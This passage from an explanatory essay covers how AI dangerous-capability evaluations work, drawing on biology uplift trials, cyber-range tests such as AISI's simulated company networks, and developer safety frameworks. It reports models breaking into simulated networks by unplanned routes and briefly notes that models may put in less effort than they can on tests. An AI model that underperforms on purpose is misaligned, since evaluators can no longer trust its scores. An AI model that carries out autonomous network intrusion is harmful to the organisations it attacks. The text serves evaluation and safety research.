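Recovery probably matters more in METR's tasks than in a running total. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. Performance on such tasks is getting harder to measure as agents improve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

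An ordinary test of a single step can't measure how well an agent recovers from earlier mistakes, because there are none. An evaluator could instead start the agent halfway through a task with a mistake already in it, such as a wrong insurance number on a form, and see whether the agent corrects it before sending the form.

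## Can tests of parts show that a model is unable to do something dangerous?

Evaluators can't let a beginner try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, or let a model break into a real company's network without permission. Instead, they test parts of these goals or harmless versions of them. In biology, for example, they ask written questions about failed experiments, or have people work with a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

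Harmless versions can be slow and expensive. METR (2026) published an account by one of the researchers behind a laboratory trial that cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Benchmarks aren't always cheaper to create (two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, according to the account), but evaluators can rerun them on each new model in the days or weeks before its release.

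### Arguing from a missing skill

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe can use a simple argument:

1. The dangerous goal requires skill S.
2. The model lacks S.
3. So the model can't reach the goal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it does not depend on having a complete list of parts or a rule for combining them. One missing skill is enough to prevent success if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every route to the goal requires it. A weak bottleneck skill limits how often the model can succeed. If every success requires S, and the model gets S right in only 2% of its attempts at the goal, it reaches the goal in at most 2% of attempts, however good its other skills are. That may not be reassuring if failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success could be as high as 64%.

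Testing S doesn't establish the first premise. A model that can't do S may reach the goal by another route, and an evaluator can only list the routes that somebody has thought of. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a simulated company network without deliberately including a way in. Two OpenAI models still found ways in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

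Someone or something else may also supply S. A language model can't grow cells, but it can advise a person who does. A laboratory robot could supply some of the manual skill, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, lists models' ability to run automated laboratories as a concern. So the second premise should be that the model, its user and their tools all lack S. This is much harder to test because users differ, and a skill that a novice lacks may be routine for a trained biologist.

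A model can also fail a test of S even if it has S. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents real records of biology experiments up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An expert user could probably supply such a hint, so a low score wouldn't rule out that the model could help an expert, though a novice might not know what to hint at. The evidence is limited to 20 tasks, which each agent attempted once.

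Refusals cause a similar problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a long virology task and scored every refusal as zero. This is reasonable for measuring how much help an ordinary user would get, but a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. Models may also put in less effort than they could, as in the block-stacking experiments.

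Even repeated genuine failures don't prove that a model is unable to do a task. If it fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, the 95% upper confidence limit.

The opposite argument is that a model can reach the goal because it has all the skills the goal requires. This argument does need a complete list of skills. It also assumes that the model can combine them in a single piece of work, which many of the models in earlier sections couldn't do reliably. So a model can look more dangerous than it is if it passes a set of component tests, or safer than it is if it fails one.

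### Biology: from written questions to the laboratory

Knowledge used to be the skill that models lacked. According to METR, companies could partly rely on models scoring below experts on biology benchmarks to help rule out danger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies could no longer point to low scores as reassurance, but the result didn't show that a beginner could put a model's answers to use.

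Written plans are closer to the real task than short questions. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked models from 2024 for instructions on genetically modifying a petunia. An automatic grader judged 86% of the answers from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to be feasible. But human experts who checked a small sample of accepted answers from various models lowered the marks of more than 70%. A common fault was failing to name a required material precisely, which may or may not have mattered in practice. Pencharz and colleagues also point out that a written plan involves no trial and error, although fixing failed experiments is likely to be a major bottleneck.

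Uplift studies measure what people can do with a model's help by comparing people who have access to a model with people who have only the internet. Two such studies from 2026 used models of about the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, but got very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied biology tasks done on a computer. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and worked on eight sets of tasks for up to 13 hours at a time. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 people who did the coding tasks to work with or without models. The design was weaker for the other tasks, where ten people alternated between the two.

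The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices sometimes limited performance on these tasks. An evaluator who tested only the novices would have underestimated what the models could contribute to a more skilful user.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two groups and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants had no protocols or human guidance but could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

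| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The group with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the group with models completed the step in 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

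So few people completed the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the first row does not show that models gave no help. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The planners had expected 18.8% to succeed without models and 40.4% with them.

The trial also tested parts, even though the work was physical. Participants did the core tasks separately and didn't use the product of one in the next. They also had a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to set one up or obtain materials. Even if models had helped a lot, the trial wouldn't have shown whether a novice could complete a whole project. A few people completed all three tasks with only the internet, so a lack of laboratory experience makes such work harder but not impossible.

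### Finding the bottleneck

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A common explanation for why models helped so much more at the computer is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation, since videos show people what to do with their hands.

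Some of the trial's tasks were also easier or harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They thought growing cells would be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the novices without models managed it. Assembling DNA was harder than they expected. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for this task, and novices who used them requested the correct materials no more often than those who didn't.

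*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analyzes participants' conversations with the models. Incorrect advice was frequent, but the paper's chart shows accuracy rising between mid-2025 and 2026. If wrong advice was part of what held novices back, newer models may already have removed that obstacle, even if novices' manual skills haven't changed. The trial's result is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026, and the argument from a missing skill has to be made again for each new generation of models.

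Breaking the work into parts made this diagnosis possible, because the completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% couldn't have shown whether people failed through clumsiness or bad advice. New component tests could track the same bottleneck. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data, because the tidy charts and images in many benchmarks may leave out the ambiguity of real experiments.

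Removing one bottleneck may still increase the overall danger less than one might expect. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The smaller increase makes sense if many potential attackers either already have the laboratory skills or would still face other obstacles.

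### Cybersecurity: from exercises to whole networks

Cybersecurity evaluators can come much closer to testing the whole task, because a simulated network can contain the same software as a real one. Their narrow tests are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. Broader tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish.

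Earlier in 2026, models did much better on narrow tests than on a full simulated attack. According to AISI scores reported by gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level exercises and Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. On a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. The exercises showed roughly how the two models compared, but not how often either would get through a network.

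Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more detailed comparison. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested two OpenAI models on a suite of narrow tasks called Atomic Challenges. It also tested them on multi-stage attacks and on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
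| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |

Astra scored modestly higher than Sol on the atomic tasks, but its success rate on the broader tests was more than double Sol's. Part of the reason is that Sol was already close to the maximum score in two of the three atomic domains, which left little room for improvement. The multi-stage attacks also require planning, adapting and recovering from failures, which narrow tasks mostly don't test.

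An evaluator can easily misidentify a bottleneck. Sol and Astra had almost the same score on evasion (avoiding detection) but very different results on the multi-stage attacks, so evasion, at least as the atomic tasks measure it, can't have been Sol's main limitation. An evaluator who assumed that every serious attack requires evasion might also have predicted that Astra, which manages it only half the time, could complete at most about half of the multi-stage attacks. Astra averaged 59%, though with ten scenarios and 22 atomic challenges, chance could account for the excess.

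In December 2026, AISI reported an even sharper contrast on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI spent five months building and securing the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

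A model that scored 94% and 85% on two sets of atomic tasks never got through this network, while one that scored 100% on both got through in every run that finished. Nobody could have predicted that difference by putting the scores into the product rule. According to Constantin, the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. None of these activities is among Irregular's three atomic domains.

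Success on a range is direct evidence that the model can combine its skills. That evidence doesn't depend on a list of parts, but it does depend on how closely the range resembles a real target. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The absence of defenders matters particularly because evasion was the one atomic domain in which Astra was weak. A real security team might have stopped it, and its 12 successes out of 12 don't measure how often that would happen.

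### How developers use these tests

Developers publish safety frameworks that set out levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level requires. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

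A model could reach the level by meeting only the condition about flaws, which is a single skill, even if it can't conduct an entire attack. To rule the level out, OpenAI has to show that the model meets neither condition. Narrow tests alone can't show this, because models with fairly similar atomic scores can differ enormously on whole attacks, as Sol and Astra do.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that preliminary evaluation results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at launch, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results to support this level for both Astra models. Irregular's results would have left the rating less clear. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in part of a common browser, but it solved none of the challenges in the most difficult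 category, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets.

A company can also argue that releasing a model would add little danger to what already exists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a small trial that tested whether an early version of Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a competing model. The novices had to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and the evaluators checked it for 14 things that success in a laboratory would require. Reflection used the result as one input in assessing how much risk Beam's release would add (its marginal risk).

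This argument requires good evidence that the two models are about equally helpful, but it doesn't require Beam to lack any skill. If the models were equally helpful, releasing Beam might add little risk even if both were dangerous. A small trial can't provide much of that evidence, and Reflection acknowledges that the study isn't statistically significant. It also lists what a written plan leaves out: tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, troubleshooting, and access to materials and equipment. Those omissions could make a good plan look more dangerous than it is. They could also hide a difference between the models if one were much better at explaining why an experiment had failed. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

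In its account of the biology trial, METR proposes using both kinds of test. Researchers would run laboratory trials perhaps twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, and developers would rely on the benchmarks for models released in between. METR says this works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release and a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

Component tests are also useful as an early warning, even when they can't establish that a model is dangerous. Sol's high atomic scores came before any model had solved Zero Energy, so a defender who took them seriously would have had some time to prepare. In biology, o3's troubleshooting score was also a warning, although the trial that followed found at most a modest benefit to novices. Such false alarms can lead to safeguards that block legitimate scientific questions. But METR estimates that the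 filters which block dangerous biology requests took months to develop, and it distinguishes between when a company should start building safeguards and when they must work reliably. A high score on component tests can be a good reason to start building safeguards well before anyone has shown that a model can complete the full task.
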